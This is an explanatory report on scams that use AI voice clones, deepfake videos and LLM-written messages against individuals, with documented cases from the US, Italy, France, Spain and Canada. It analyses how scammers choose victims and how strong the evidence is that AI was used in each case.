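# AI-generated voice, video and text scams against individuals: the documented cases and how victims are chosen

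## What AI-enabled scams are and what it means to be targeted

An AI-enabled scam is a fraud in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system produced some of the voice, image, video or text that deceives the victim. *ScamGPT* (Swartz, Marwick and Larson, 2025) defines a scam as a fraud that deceives someone into willingly sending money or sharing personal information. The victim's participation distinguishes a scam from other crimes, such as the theft of a card number. Most of the stories scammers tell are old, such as a grandson in jail who needs bail, a new online friend who knows a good investment, or an officer with a warrant. Scammers used them long before cheap voice cloning, and many still do so without any AI. American adults lost roughly $68 billion to scams of every kind in 2025, according to a Gallup estimate cited in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*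 (Arshad, 2026), but only some of those losses involved AI.

### What AI adds to older frauds

A voice clone is synthetic speech made from a recording of a particular person to sound like them. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) distinguishes it from ordinary text-to-speech, which reads typed text aloud in any voice, and from voice conversion, which makes a sentence spoken by one person sound as if another person said it. A cloning system reduces the recording to a numerical description of the speaker and uses that description to turn typed text into speech. Early systems needed a large collection of recordings for each new voice, but some recent ones need only a few seconds of audio.

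Scammers use cloned voices in existing types of fraud. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives the example of a grandparent who has heard of such scams but believes the call because it sounds just like the grandson. In *FBI warns of virtual kidnapping scams*, Fox News described an older fake-kidnapping routine that didn't use a cloned voice. A woman screams for help, the frightened parent blurts out a child's name, and the caller then claims to be holding that child. With a clone, the caller can identify the child without the parent's help, but the voice works only on people who know that child, whereas the scream can be used on any parent. The caller therefore has to connect a recording with a relative's phone number before dialing, so cloning a private person's voice implies that the target was chosen to some extent beforehand.

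A deepfake is synthetic video, image or audio that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not, so a voice clone in a scam call is an audio deepfake. The simplest use is to fake an endorsement from someone well known. Swartz and her co-authors describe videos from 2023 in which Elon Musk seemed to promote a trading platform called Quantum AI. The videos had tens of thousands of views on Facebook and led to "brokers" who showed investors invented balances that nobody could withdraw. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) lists another use, videos that "prove" an online contact is a real person. Asking a stranger to appear on camera is therefore a weaker test of who they are than it used to be.

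Scammers generate written messages with large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text, such as those behind chatbots. According to the FBI, LLMs help them create more fake profiles, write messages faster and avoid the spelling and grammar mistakes that once gave foreign scammers away. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) found similar uses when they interviewed 145 people from inside romance-baiting scams, in which weeks of friendly or romantic messages lead to a fake investment. Workers used ChatGPT to translate, polish their tone and draft replies based on the chat so far.

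Swartz told UVA Today, in *How is AI enhancing scams?*, that researched, personalized scams once took whole teams and targeted high-value individuals such as chief executives, but that it now takes far fewer resources to run them on ordinary people. Her claim doesn't establish how many scammers work this way. A deceptive message written for one recipient, using information about that person, is called spear phishing. OpenAI's 2026 report on abuse of its models, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, found that offenders typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts.

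### The stages of a scam

A scam against a person can have five stages. The scammer finds a name or number, makes contact, builds trust, takes payment and then returns for more. Some scams skip stages, and the stages vary greatly in length.

Romance-baiting is a slower scam, which Gressel and colleagues divide into three stages called Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook, workers send messages in bulk, often pretending to have the wrong number, and ask those who reply about their age, job, family and investments. The Line is a friendship built over weeks or months. In the Sinker, a senior operator steers the victim to a fraudulent investment platform, allows a small withdrawal to make the platform look sound, then presses for larger sums. When the victim tries to take the money out, the scammers demand invented fees, so they are already trying to take more money before the victim knows there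 was a fraud.

OpenAI's investigators use a looser scheme of "ping" (outreach), "zing" (emotion) and "sting" (taking the money). It also fits fast scams, because the emotion can be panic. In a distress scam, where a supposed relative in trouble needs money at once, trust-building may last seconds. *Authorities warn virtual kidnapping scams are on the rise* (Jablon, 2017) describes how Valerie Sobel heard what she took to be her daughter screaming and wired $4,000 over the next few hours. Such callers insist that the victim stay on the line, which stops her from calling her child.

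Scammers do not always find a name first. Investigators quoted in the U.S. Army's *US Army CID* bulletin say that some callers dial consecutive numbers until they reach someone they can frighten.

Victims can also be targeted again through a new fraud with different characters. In a recovery scam, someone offers to help an earlier victim recover lost money for a fee. The FBI has warned of a related scheme in which criminals pose as staff of its Internet Crime Complaint Center, which takes reports of online fraud. They seek out previous victims and use AI-generated videos to support the impersonation.

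### Contact, answer, payment and renewed contact

News reports and surveys use "targeted" to mean that a scammer contacted someone, that the person answered, that the person paid, or that a scammer contacted the same person again. Exposure means only being contacted, whether or not anything follows. Victimization means losing money or personal information.

Official statistics do not always define scam victims the same way. In *Personal Fraud* (2023), the Australian Bureau of Statistics estimated that 13.2 million of the country's 20.4 million people aged 15 and over had read, viewed or listened to a scam approach in a year, and that 552,000 had responded. The bureau counts everyone who responded as a victim, including people who only asked for more information or opened a link, some of whom lost nothing. By that definition, 2.7 percent of people aged 15 and over were victims, and the bureau's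 *1 in 7 Australians experienced personal fraud* gives the same rate for 2024–25.

*Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) separates people who answered a scammer from people who lost money. It surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organization. Forty-seven percent had not engaged with the scammer, 30 percent had engaged without losing money, and 23 percent had lost some. So 53 percent had answered in some way, compared with about 4 percent of Australians exposed to a scam. The gap probably arises because people rarely report a message they deleted, so a sample of people who filed reports leaves out most of those who ignored one. Differences between the countries can hardly explain so large a gap.

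Someone who paid a scammer last year and gets another scam call this year has encountered a second scam, but is a repeat victim only if they suffer a second loss. Scammers could call earlier victims far more often than other people and still get less from each call, if those victims had learned to hang up.

### How a person comes to be selected

A person can be exposed to a scam without being chosen. Targeting is the scammer's choice of whom to contact and whom to keep pursuing. A particular person ends up dealing with a scammer in roughly three ways.

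Scammers sometimes choose whom to target. Officials told Jablon that some fake kidnappers looked up children's names and other facts on social media to frighten specific families. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance-baiting network that often targeted American men in their 40s in medical professions by replying to their posts about golf. The network was targeting a type of man more than named individuals, though someone still had to find and answer each post.

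An advertising system may select the targets instead. The same OpenAI report describes a romance scam that found its victims through social media ads. The scammer supplies the ad, perhaps with a rough description of the audience, and the platform's software selects who sees it. The scammer may know nothing about a viewer until that viewer clicks.

Other victims select themselves by answering a message or call that scammers send to many people. Wrong-number texts work this way, and so does dialing numbers in sequence, although the Army's investigators add that callers sometimes start with affluent area codes, which is a crude form of targeting.

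These routes can follow one another within a single case, so whether a victim was targeted depends on the stage of the scam. The workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed wrote to strangers in bulk, then sorted the replies and dropped people who had little money or remained doubtful. A victim who lost her savings in the third month was one of many strangers contacted on the first day, but by the end the scammers had deliberately chosen her.

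The number of victims in a group is the number of people contacted multiplied by the share who pay, so victim counts alone can't show whom scammers targeted. In a hypothetical case, one gang calls 1,000 people over 70 and 1,000 people under 40, and 30 of the older group and 10 of the younger group pay. A second gang calls 3,000 people over 70 and 1,000 under 40, and 1% of each group pays, which also makes 30 older victims and 10 younger ones. The police see the same victim counts for both gangs, even though the first called equal numbers of older and younger people and the second called three times as many older people as younger people.

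Complaint figures also depend on another unknown, the share of victims who report. In the 2021–22 Australian survey, 57 percent of victims reported to at least one authority, counting banks as authorities.

In the same survey, Australians aged 15 to 24 had a lower victimization rate than the population as a whole (1.8 percent against 2.7), but fewer of them had been exposed to a scam (53 percent against 65). Among those exposed, about 3.4 percent of young people responded, compared with 4.2 percent overall. Part of the difference in victimization therefore comes from exposure and part from what people did afterwards. These rates are rough because someone who deletes a message unread does not count as exposed.

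Unreported contacts can also distort comparisons between channels. In the survey by DeLiema and colleagues, 11 percent of people whom scammers reached by phone lost money, compared with 53 percent of those reached through social media. This difference does not establish that social media scams are about five times as persuasive, because a person who scrolls past a fraudulent advertisement usually never learns that it was one and so doesn't report it.

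### How anyone knows that AI was used

The evidence behind claims that a scam involved AI varies widely in quality. It can be sorted into three grades: recovered files or a confession, an investigator's finding, and the victim's own inference from how something sounded or looked.

The best evidence of AI use in scams comes from records of what scammers did and from insiders' own accounts. OpenAI can see what scam networks typed into its models because the accounts are on its own service. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders from late 2024 into 2025, and all 34 said their operations used ChatGPT daily. The interviewers found their subjects largely through aid groups and survivor networks, so the sample isn't random, but people's accounts of their own daily work are hard to dismiss. Such evidence shows that an operation used a model, but it seldom shows whether a machine wrote the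 message that persuaded a particular person to pay.

A police statement that a scam used AI is only as reliable as the examination behind it. In *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice*, Cole (2026) reports that Florida law enforcement said scammers had cloned a sheriff's voice for a voicemail to a resident. The voicemail provided a recording to examine, but Cole reports no test that would distinguish a clone from a good mimic. Reports of similar calls in Georgia and Pennsylvania the same month did not explicitly mention cloning, only that the callers sometimes sounded like local officers. Police in Ontario were more open about their uncertainty. After an elderly resident lost $9,150 to a caller whose voice seemed almost identical to a relative's, a constable told Global News that voice-changing technology "may or may not have been used".

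Most accounts of scams using a relative's cloned voice rest on the victim's inference that the voice was cloned. Deborah Del Mastro, a Californian mother whose case Arshad describes, wired $5,400 in May 2026 after hearing a panicked voice she was sure was her daughter's. She may well have heard a clone, but her certainty is weak evidence of that because people judge these voices badly. In one experiment that Sun and colleagues review, listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80 percent of the time, and were right only about 60 percent of the time when asked whether a voice was AI-generated. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) used 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, and its participants did worse than chance. They mistook AI voices for human ones, and often mistook human recordings for AI.

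Sobel was convinced that she heard her daughter in 2017, years before systems such as VALL-E (2023) could clone a voice from a few seconds of sound. She was convinced even though a parent may know a child's voice better than a volunteer knows the voice in a test clip. She suspected that the callers had altered her daughter's voicemail greeting. They may have, but a stranger's scream and a mother's fear would explain the call equally well. A Los Angeles police sergeant in the same report did not recognize the voice that called him "Daddy", but he bargained over the ransom anyway because he could not take the risk.

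Surveys also depend on victims knowing whether AI was used. In the Gallup study that Arshad cites, 12 percent of reported scams involved AI or a deepfake, and Arshad notes that the true share may be higher because victims do not always realize. Some victims counted in the 12 percent may also have heard a human being. Kansas City police had seen few reported cases, and a spokesman said in *AI scams create new risks for police* (Axios, 2025) that any of these calls could be using AI, but "we haven't received any reports of the victim knowing it was AI-generated".

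## Cases in which the caller imitates a relative or a known official

Whether a caller used a cloned voice also bears on how the caller chose the victim. A caller using a clone of a child's voice has to reach that child's parent, while a stranger sobbing into the phone can try any parent. In most of the well-known cases, nobody has established whether the victim heard a clone or a stranger, so what the callers said and seemed to know is evidence on both questions.

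### A fake kidnapping in California, 2026

On May 14, 2026, a man called Deborah Del Mastro while she was at breakfast in Martinez, California, and asked who she was. He said he had her daughter with him and asked whether the daughter had panic attacks. Del Mastro then heard a woman crying and apologizing. In *The Worst Day of My Life* (2026), her testimony to the US Senate's aging committee, she writes in capitals that it was her daughter's voice. The man claimed that the daughter had seen a cocaine deal and that his boss in a Mexican cartel had told him to take her, and he demanded $20,000.

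Del Mastro left the house with the man still on the line, mouthing to her husband that someone had kidnapped her daughter. The caller told her to keep her phone charged, because if they lost contact she would never see her daughter again. She sent $2,000 to Mexico from a Walmart. He said the transfer had gone wrong and told her to send it again. She couldn't afford to, so he settled for another $500 from a second account. By then she had locked her keys in her car. Her husband came to get her, and the caller demanded money from him too. He sent $1,700. About four hours into the call, Del Mastro heard the voice again, saying sadly that it was sorry and loved her. Then a second, harsher man came on and threatened the family. The scammers demanded another $2,000 and accepted $1,200, which brought the total to $5,400. They said they had released the daughter at a Walmart in nearby Pittsburg.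 Del Mastro didn't find her there, so she called her daughter, who answered from work.

The caller showed very little knowledge of the family. He began by asking who had answered, and the testimony does not mention him naming the mother or daughter at the outset. He may have asked about panic attacks to prepare the mother for a voice distorted by sobbing, rather than because he had inside information. He also showed no sign of knowing what the couple owned. Del Mastro writes on her fundraising page, *Support for Deborah and Paul After a Terrifying Scam*, that she and her husband are retired musicians who live on Social Security and what they earn by playing, and that the $5,400 was all they had in their savings and checking accounts.

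Nobody has said publicly where he got her number. The call appeared to be local, but scammers can falsify the number that a phone displays. Del Mastro writes that she has no idea how he connected her to the voice. Erin West, who founded the anti-scam organization Operation Shamrock, told Quigley (2026), in *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI*, that scammers often take audio from social media or phone calls, but she was speaking about scams in general. Martinez police were still investigating.

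The evidence that a machine made the voice is therefore Del Mastro's own recognition of it as her daughter's, which is the weakest grade of evidence. She recognized it twice, hours apart, though by the second time she already believed that the man had her daughter. Both times the voice said only a few short things that would fit almost any family. According to her fundraising page, the caller dictated what she could say to her "daughter" during the second exchange, which would have kept either a recording or an actress from having to answer an awkward question. Leib (2026) described the AI as "suspected" in the headline, *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice*, while Quigley reported its use as a fact.

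A more recent story has even weaker evidence. TechRadar's *'It 100% sounded just like her'*, from September 2026, opens with a man's post on X about a call in his wife's voice asking for a credit card to pay for gas. His wife was at home with him at the time. She also drives an electric car, so if someone did clone her voice, they didn't know that about her. The man didn't record the call, but he guessed that a person was speaking through a voice filter because the replies came too fast for AI.

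### The car crash and the bail money

Sharon Brightwell of Dover, Florida, lost $15,000 in July 2025 after a call from someone who sounded like her daughter, crying. The caller said she had been texting while driving and had hit a pregnant woman. A man then took over, claiming to be the daughter's lawyer, and asked for bail in cash. According to WFLA's *Hillsborough woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter's voice* (2025), he told Brightwell not to tell the bank what the money was for, saying it might hurt her daughter's credit. She put the cash in a box, and a driver collected it from her house. The scammers called again to say the unborn child had died and the family, "Christian people", would not sue if she paid another $30,000. Before she could pay, her grandson and a family friend got the real daughter on the phone.

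The two local television stations that interviewed Brightwell differ on which number the call came from, a detail that bears on how the scammers chose her. WFLA reported that the number looked like her daughter's. In FOX 13's *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter*, the voice says she is calling from a different number because the authorities have taken her phone. If the daughter's number was displayed, the scammers had linked mother and daughter beforehand, whereas with an unfamiliar number they need not have known that Brightwell had a daughter. The explanation about the phone makes little sense on a call from the daughter's own number, which perhaps favors FOX 13's version, but WFLA also mentions the confiscated phone.

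The driver knew Brightwell's address, though she may have given it during the call. She suspects that the scammers researched her family online, and the family thinks they took the voice from videos on Facebook or another site. When FOX 13 reported the case, county detectives had not publicly confirmed that AI was used. The evidence that the voice was cloned is Brightwell's own certainty ("I know my daughter's cry"), as it was with Del Mastro.

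Five years earlier, a caller had told nearly the same story to Gary Schildhorn, a 67-year-old business lawyer in Philadelphia. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Philly lawyer nearly wired $9,000 to a stranger* (2020) describes the call. A crying voice said, "Dad, it's me, Brett", and said he had injured a pregnant woman in an accident, was in custody and had a public defender. A second, calm caller then posed as the defender, "Barry Goldstein", and gave Schildhorn the number of a false court clerk, who told him how to pay $9,000 in bail. All this took about ten minutes. Schildhorn had almost reached his bank when the real Brett, alerted by his wife through his workplace, called to say he was fine.

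This caller opened with the name of Gary Schildhorn's son, Brett, so somebody had connected that name with Schildhorn's number. A marketing executive at a company that sells protection against scam calls told the Inquirer that scammers get such information from data breaches, voicemail greetings and social media, but nobody traced the source in this case. Two of the three numbers that called Schildhorn appeared to have local area codes, which is partly why he answered; he thought it might be a client. A reporter who called "Barry" a week later found him still posing as an attorney and claiming to be the best in the country. Two days after that, the line was dead, and a police detective concluded it had been a burner phone.

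Schildhorn was as sure of the voice as Brightwell was, including its cadence and choice of words, and he suspected AI. He also admitted that the crying could have hidden differences. Cloning from a short recording was much less developed in early 2020, and the FTC told the Inquirer that it had received only a "very small handful" of complaints about AI voice scams, compared with more than 20,000 reports in the previous year of scammers posing as a friend or relative. A former head of computer crime at the federal prosecutor's office in Philadelphia had never seen such a scam. A crying impostor who knew the right name is therefore a more likely explanation than a clone. Brightwell's caller may have used a clone in 2025, but the same plot could work without one.

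A third family, also in Florida, had a more obvious source for the voice. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *AI Voice-Cloning Scam Targets Florida Family* (2024) concerns Jay Shooster, whose parents heard what they took to be their son asking for $30,000 in bail. The entry traces the voice to 15 seconds of a television appearance. Arshad cites Consumer Reports tests in which four of six commercial products readily cloned a voice from public audio, with no technical check that the speaker had agreed. The clip therefore made cloning possible, but it doesn't prove that anyone cloned Shooster's voice. The entry, which a machine wrote, is also unreliable about the loss, since it describes the parents as "almost" paying and, a few lines later, the father as wiring the money.

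### The voice of Italy's defense minister, 2025

In early February 2025, callers contacted some of the richest people in Italy in the name of the defense minister, Guido Crosetto, and asked for help paying ransoms for journalists supposedly held hostage in the Middle East. Euronews (2025) reported that they usually asked for about €1 million, to be sent to an account in Hong Kong. Massimo Moratti, an oil businessman and former president of the football club Inter Milan, sent two transfers to a Dutch account, worth just over €900,000 in total according to Corriere della Sera's *Entrepreneurs defrauded under the name of Crosetto* (2025). When Moratti spoke to the real Crosetto, the minister told him to go to the police at once, so investigators could start while the gang was still calling other people.

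*Truffa del falso Crosetto, sentiti imprenditori e staff* (2025), from the Italian news agency ANSA, mentions witnesses who had spoken to the false minister, a false general or supposed members of the minister's staff. Some of these witnesses were employees of the industrial families, not the owners. The callers had evidently found ways to reach very wealthy people or their offices, but the source of the phone numbers has not been made public. They also made their own numbers look genuine, and one had a Rome prefix and resembled the ministry's numbers, according to L'Unione Sarda's *The scam in the name of Crosetto*. Investigators assumed that the callers' story drew on the recent case of Cecilia Sala, an Italian journalist whom Iran had detained, which the targets would have seen in the news.

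Recordings of Crosetto are easy to find because ministers often speak in public. The same is true of the Florida sheriff whose voice scammers reportedly cloned in 2026 for a voicemail to a resident. Scammers can use an official's voice on anyone who might obey or help that official, so they don't need to know about the target's family. The imitation may also not need to be as accurate as one of a relative, because many targets will know the official's voice mainly from television.

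The evidence that the Crosetto calls used AI is still incomplete. In *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history* (2025), ANSA calls the voice AI-generated, whereas L'Unione Sarda writes of someone imitating the minister. Neither cites a recording or a test. A good mimic could have made the calls, and Crosetto's complaint to the police establishes only that he didn't make them himself.

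LaPresse's *Milan Crosetto scam, Moratti's money found in Dutch account* (2025) reported that Milan prosecutors had the money blocked within days. The investigation led to two Dutch men, aged 50 and 60, who held the accounts. Investigators thought both were possibly acting for others, so the two men may have had no part in choosing the targets. After Moratti paid, the callers asked him for another million, according to ANSA's sources. L'Unione Sarda reported that they kept calling him for days after he had complained to the police.

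### Jennifer DeStefano, Arizona, 2023

The best-known case is also one of the most doubtful. On January 20, 2023, Jennifer DeStefano answered a call from an unknown number outside a dance studio in Scottsdale, Arizona, and heard a girl sob, "Mom! I messed up!" *'Mom, these bad men have me'* (Karimi) reports that a man then said he had her daughter and would drug her and leave her in Mexico if DeStefano called anyone. He demanded $1 million, then lowered the demand to $50,000. When DeStefano asked how to wire the money, he said he would instead pick her up in a van, put a bag over her head, and take her to hand over cash. Another mother called 911, and the dispatcher recognized the call as a common hoax. After about four minutes, someone handed DeStefano a phone with her 15-year-old daughter, Brianna, on the line, safe in bed at a ski resort.

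DeStefano paid nothing. Police told her that it was probably a prank and that they wouldn't investigate, according to CBN News' *'Parent's Worst Nightmare'*.

Brianna really was away from home, training for a ski race, and she had a public Instagram account with videos from her races. A scammer could have learned about the trip and copied her voice from there. DeStefano thought most of the account's followers were friends and family, and wondered instead whether someone had recorded Brianna saying hello on an earlier silent call. She never found out. In her accounts of the call, though, neither the girl nor the man needed to know anything about the family, because "Mom" and "your daughter" would have worked on any mother whose daughter was somewhere else.

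The case for a cloned voice is weaker than in 2026, partly because of the date. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Karimi that as far as he knew, the software of the time couldn't reproduce a range of emotion such as a terrified child's, although he couldn't entirely exclude it. DeStefano also recalled "multiple back-and-forths" with the voice, which a few prepared clips can't easily produce. Software that alters a live speaker's voice could, but it would have had the same trouble with sobbing. A girl or woman acting the part fits these details better. Police had not verified any use of AI, and an FBI spokeswoman told Karimi that the bureau had seen no rise in virtual kidnappings since voice-cloning tools appeared.

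The doubts disappeared from accounts of the case when DeStefano testified to a Senate subcommittee that June, although nobody had produced new evidence. The witness list on the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023) page describes her as "Victim of AI Deepfake Kidnapping / Extortion Scam", and Courthouse News, covering the hearing, called the voice a convincing AI-generated clone. Gizmodo's *Mom Recounts 'Terrorizing' Deepfake Kidnapping Scam in Gripping Testimony* also treats the deepfake as established. It reports her testimony that her own mother had received a call in what sounded like a brother's voice, asking for money for a hospital bill. Two such calls in one family might mean that somebody held data on its members, or equally that these calls are common.

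### How the callers seem to have chosen

Only the Italian targets were clearly chosen for their money. The other callers demanded large sums, apparently without knowing whether the victim had them. DeStefano's caller cut his demand by 95 percent within minutes, and Del Mastro's took the $500 he could get. A scammer loses nothing by starting high, and he can learn from the victim's answer how much he can take. The $15,000 demanded from Brightwell may have been part of a script, since a second woman in her county nearly lost the same amount that month, according to Ground News' *Second Hillsborough County Woman Nearly Tricked Out of $15,000*.

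Schildhorn's call is the best evidence that scammers choose victims by their family ties. The son's name is stronger evidence than the sound of his voice, because a crying stranger can sound like a son but will rarely guess his name. In Brightwell's case, the evidence for such selection depends on which television station reported the phone number correctly. In the Del Mastro and DeStefano cases, it depends almost entirely on whether the voice was a clone, so citing either case as proof that scammers research families assumes the voice was cloned, which is in dispute.

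It is harder to tell whether scammers choose victims by age, because some of their stories only work on older people. Brightwell and Del Mastro had retired, and Schildhorn was 67. In CBS News' *How con artists use AI, apps, social engineering to target parents, grandparents*, the victim is Susan Monahan, 81, who heard a frantic young adult say, "Grandma, I-- I need your help." The scammers may have looked for people of that age. But a story about an adult child in jail can only deceive someone old enough to have one, and a caller who says "Grandma" to every woman who answers will deceive some grandmothers without knowing anyone's age. Retired people may also be more likely to be at home and to have savings within reach. The kidnapping story told to DeStefano, the mother of two teenagers, works on parents of any age.

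Where people live probably matters too. The FBI's spokeswoman told Karimi that most virtual kidnapping calls come from Mexico and go to the southwestern United States, where there are large Latin communities. The California and Arizona cases loosely fit that pattern. In Florida, the scammers needed a victim whom a driver could reach the same day. There were two attempts in one county in one month, as one would expect from a gang with a driver nearby.

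Some of these calls may have been close to random, even though the victims were certain they knew the voice. Suppose, for illustration, that a gang plays the same recording of a sobbing woman to 1,000 people. Perhaps 300 of them have a daughter who is out of sight at that moment, and one in 30 of those takes the voice for hers. Ten parents are then certain they heard their daughter, though nobody cloned her voice. Parents whose daughters were in the next room hang up and forget the call, so to an outsider it looks as if the scammers knew which daughters were away. This doesn't explain the call to Schildhorn, whose caller had a name, or the Italian cases.

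Reporters and legislators also select which victims the public hears about. In 2020 the Inquirer reported on a man who suspected AI, although such complaints were a tiny part of the total by the FTC's count. In 2026 the aging committee called Del Mastro to a hearing already titled *The AI Deception Machine* (2026), where a victim who thought she had heard an ordinary impostor would have been out of place. Some victims are close to a journalist. Tom's Guide's *Scammers said they kidnapped my husband* is a writer's account of how her mother-in-law drove from one cash machine to the next after hearing her son's voice beg her to pay. Others have a reason to seek publicity, as Brightwell and Del Mastro did when they were raising money to replace what they had lost. All of this favors victims who are sympathetic, willing to give their names and convinced about the voice. It also favors parents,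 although Arshad notes that Gallup found no difference by age in how often Americans fall victim to scams of all kinds.

People who hung up straight away are almost entirely missing from the American cases. More of them appear in the Italian case, because the targets were famous and investigators looked for everyone who had spoken to the gang. Newspapers named about ten people or families, among them Giorgio Armani, the Berettas and the owners of the Esselunga supermarkets. Most seem to have got no further than a phone call, and the Berettas thought at once that it was a scam. Only Moratti is known to have paid. One in ten is probably too high a success rate, since the gang also called people whom the press didn't name. However, ANSA's *Esselunga join Moratti, Minervini, Beretta in Crosetto case* (2025) reports prosecutors' warning that other victims may have paid, and a prominent businessman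 who lost a million euros to a false minister would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

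## Cases that begin with an advertisement or an online acquaintance

Scams that begin with an investment advertisement or a false online romance usually work more slowly than distress calls. A distress caller can start with only a phone number and finds out within minutes whether the person who answered believes him. People who click on an advertisement or write back to an online acquaintance tell the scammer who they are and what they own, often over months. In most of the well-documented cases, the scammer seems to have known little about the victim at first and learned a lot before asking for large sums.

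### Investment videos of Elon Musk and Mark Carney

The Star's *How 'deepfake Elon Musk' became the Internet's biggest scammer* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times story, describes the case of Steve Beauchamp, an 82-year-old retiree who wanted money for his family. In late 2023 he saw a video in which Elon Musk seemed to endorse an investment that promised rapid returns. He contacted the company behind the video and opened an account for $248. Over several weeks he emptied his retirement account and invested more than $690,000, all of which disappeared.

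Judy Skene, 86, of Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, began with a similar sum in the summer of 2025. Foran (2026), in *Ontario senior bilked out of $900K after falling victim to crypto scam*, reports that she saw a Facebook ad in which Prime Minister Mark Carney appeared to tell viewers that the Bank of Canada would back an investment of C$350. After she signed up and paid, someone phoned to say her money had already tripled. Over the next few months she put in everything she had and took out a C$300,000 mortgage on her condominium. A fake account showed her investment almost doubling. She lost about C$900,000, and after her last payment nobody from the scheme spoke to her again. Her condo fees and insurance payments started to bounce.

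The first payments were too small to be the main aim of either fraud. A hundred people paying $248 each would bring in $24,800, less than 4 percent of what Beauchamp alone lost. But someone who pays that much has shown that the video convinced him and that he can send money online, and the scammers now have a way to reach him. They can then find out how much money he has by talking to him. Neither Foran nor the Times describes what the victims told the scammers about their savings. In Skene's case, the scammers probably learned that she owned her home, because the mortgage became part of the fraud, and her phrase "I agreed to put a mortgage" suggests that somebody proposed it. Borrowing to add to her investment would not have been odd if it really had nearly doubled in a few months.

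The evidence of AI is better for advertisements than for most distress calls, because other people can examine the recording. According to the copy of the Times story in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, the scammers took a genuine interview with Musk and replaced his voice with a replica. Foran calls the Carney video a deepfake without citing a test. The prime minister made no such offer, so the only doubt is whether someone produced the video with AI or with ordinary editing and a mimic. There is more doubt in Deborah Del Mastro's case, where the voice may have belonged to a stranger who wasn't imitating anyone.

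Reports of AI scams can be ambiguous about the role AI played. Love Ballymena's *Victim loses £250,000 after fake AI investment advert builds web of deception* (2026) is about someone who answered an advertisement, talked to the scammers on WhatsApp and gave them remote access to a computer. The scammers then demanded further payments. The "AI" in the headline could mean that AI was used to make the advertisement or that the supposed investment was in AI. Remote access may have let the scammers see how much money the victim had without asking, since they could read the balance if the victim logged in to a bank account.

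### Anne and the false Brad Pitt

A Frenchwoman identified in the press only as Anne lost €830,000 to someone posing as the actor Brad Pitt. She was a 53-year-old interior designer when her story became public in January 2025. According to the NZ Herald, the scam began in February 2023, when she opened an Instagram account to share photos of a skiing holiday in the Alps. A user claiming to be Pitt's mother wrote that Anne would be the perfect woman for her son, and a few days later "Pitt" introduced himself.

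Anne recalled in nss magazine that she thought at first the account was fake. She asked for proof of identity, and he sent her an image of a passport. They were in touch every day. He wrote her poems and asked her to marry him, but always avoided her phone calls.

NDTV mentions an early request for €9,000, connected with luxury presents that never arrived. Anne's marriage to a millionaire was in trouble, and she told the false Pitt about the divorce settlement she expected. His demands then grew, according to The Nightly's *Scammer using AI to pose as a sick Brad Pitt duped wife*. She received €775,000. In NDTV's account, he sent pictures and videos from a hospital only after that, saying he needed a kidney operation and couldn't pay for it because his divorce had locked his accounts. The real Pitt's divorce from Angelina Jolie had been in the news for years, and Anne's own divorce may have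 made the excuse easier to believe. If Anne sent the whole settlement, as the NZ Herald reports, it made up about 93 percent of her loss.

It is unclear whether the scammer chose her for her money. Her holiday in the Alps suggests she had some, but her Instagram account was new, and he could have sent the same greeting to any number of new users. He can't have chosen her in February 2023 for her settlement, because she didn't have it yet.

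Anne began to see the truth when she came across reports of the real Pitt's new girlfriend, but the scam continued. Someone calling himself "Special FBI Agent John Smith" tried to get more money out of her, and she went to the police, according to a BBC report reprinted by Nation News. Officers on La Réunion, a French island in the Indian Ocean, were trying to trace the accounts that had received her money but had no suspect by mid-January 2025, Proto Thema (2025) reported.

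Investigators had no suspect and therefore no scammer's computer to search, so the only evidence of AI is the pictures. CBS News' *Woman who lost $850,000 to scammers posing as Brad Pitt* attributes them to AI image software, while nss magazine calls the hospital pictures photoshopped. Neither cites a test of the pictures, which were certainly fake but could have been made with either method.

The French channel TF1 withdrew its program about Anne after many people mocked her online. She said TF1 had left out her repeated doubts. She had sensibly asked for proof of identity, but the scammer had an answer ready. Other victims who saw what happened to her have a good reason to keep their own cases private.

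### The same actor in Spain

A gang in Spain also posed as Brad Pitt, though neither the police nor the press has mentioned any use of AI. Fortune's *Fake Brad Pitt swindles €352,000 from two Spanish victims* (2024) reports that the gang met two women on a website for the actor's fans. One lost €175,000 and the other €150,000, a total of €325,000 (the headline transposes two digits). According to the police, the scammers studied the women's social networks, drew up a psychological profile of each, and found that both were depressed and "lacking in affection". Officers seized a diary in which the gang had written the phrases it used.

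By July 2026 a Granada court was preparing to try 17 defendants. *The ‘fake Brad Pitt’ romance scam goes to trial in Granada* (García-Trevijano, 2026) describes excuses that the gang fitted to each woman's circumstances. One was that Pitt needed money for a film to be shot in Granada, where one of the women came from.

The Spanish police finding is the clearest evidence of deliberate selection in any of these cases. It is less clear whether the gang chose the women before contacting them, because the scammers may have read their profiles only after they answered. Either way, the work was reading and taking notes. An LLM could do that faster, but studying two people by hand is little work for a gang that hopes to take more than €100,000 from each.

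### Abigail Ruvalcaba and the false soap-opera actor

Abigail Ruvalcaba, a 66-year-old from the Los Angeles area, believed she was in a relationship with Steve Burton, who had played a leading role in the soap opera *General Hospital* since 1991. The conversation began on Facebook Messenger in October 2024 and moved to WhatsApp, according to Soap Hub. The scammer, posing as Burton, told her he had lost several homes and asked for money. Bureau of AI's *Scammer used AI deepfakes of 'General Hospital' star Steve Burton* cites a Los Angeles police report that puts her payments at $81,304 or more, some of it in Bitcoin and the rest in cash and gift cards.

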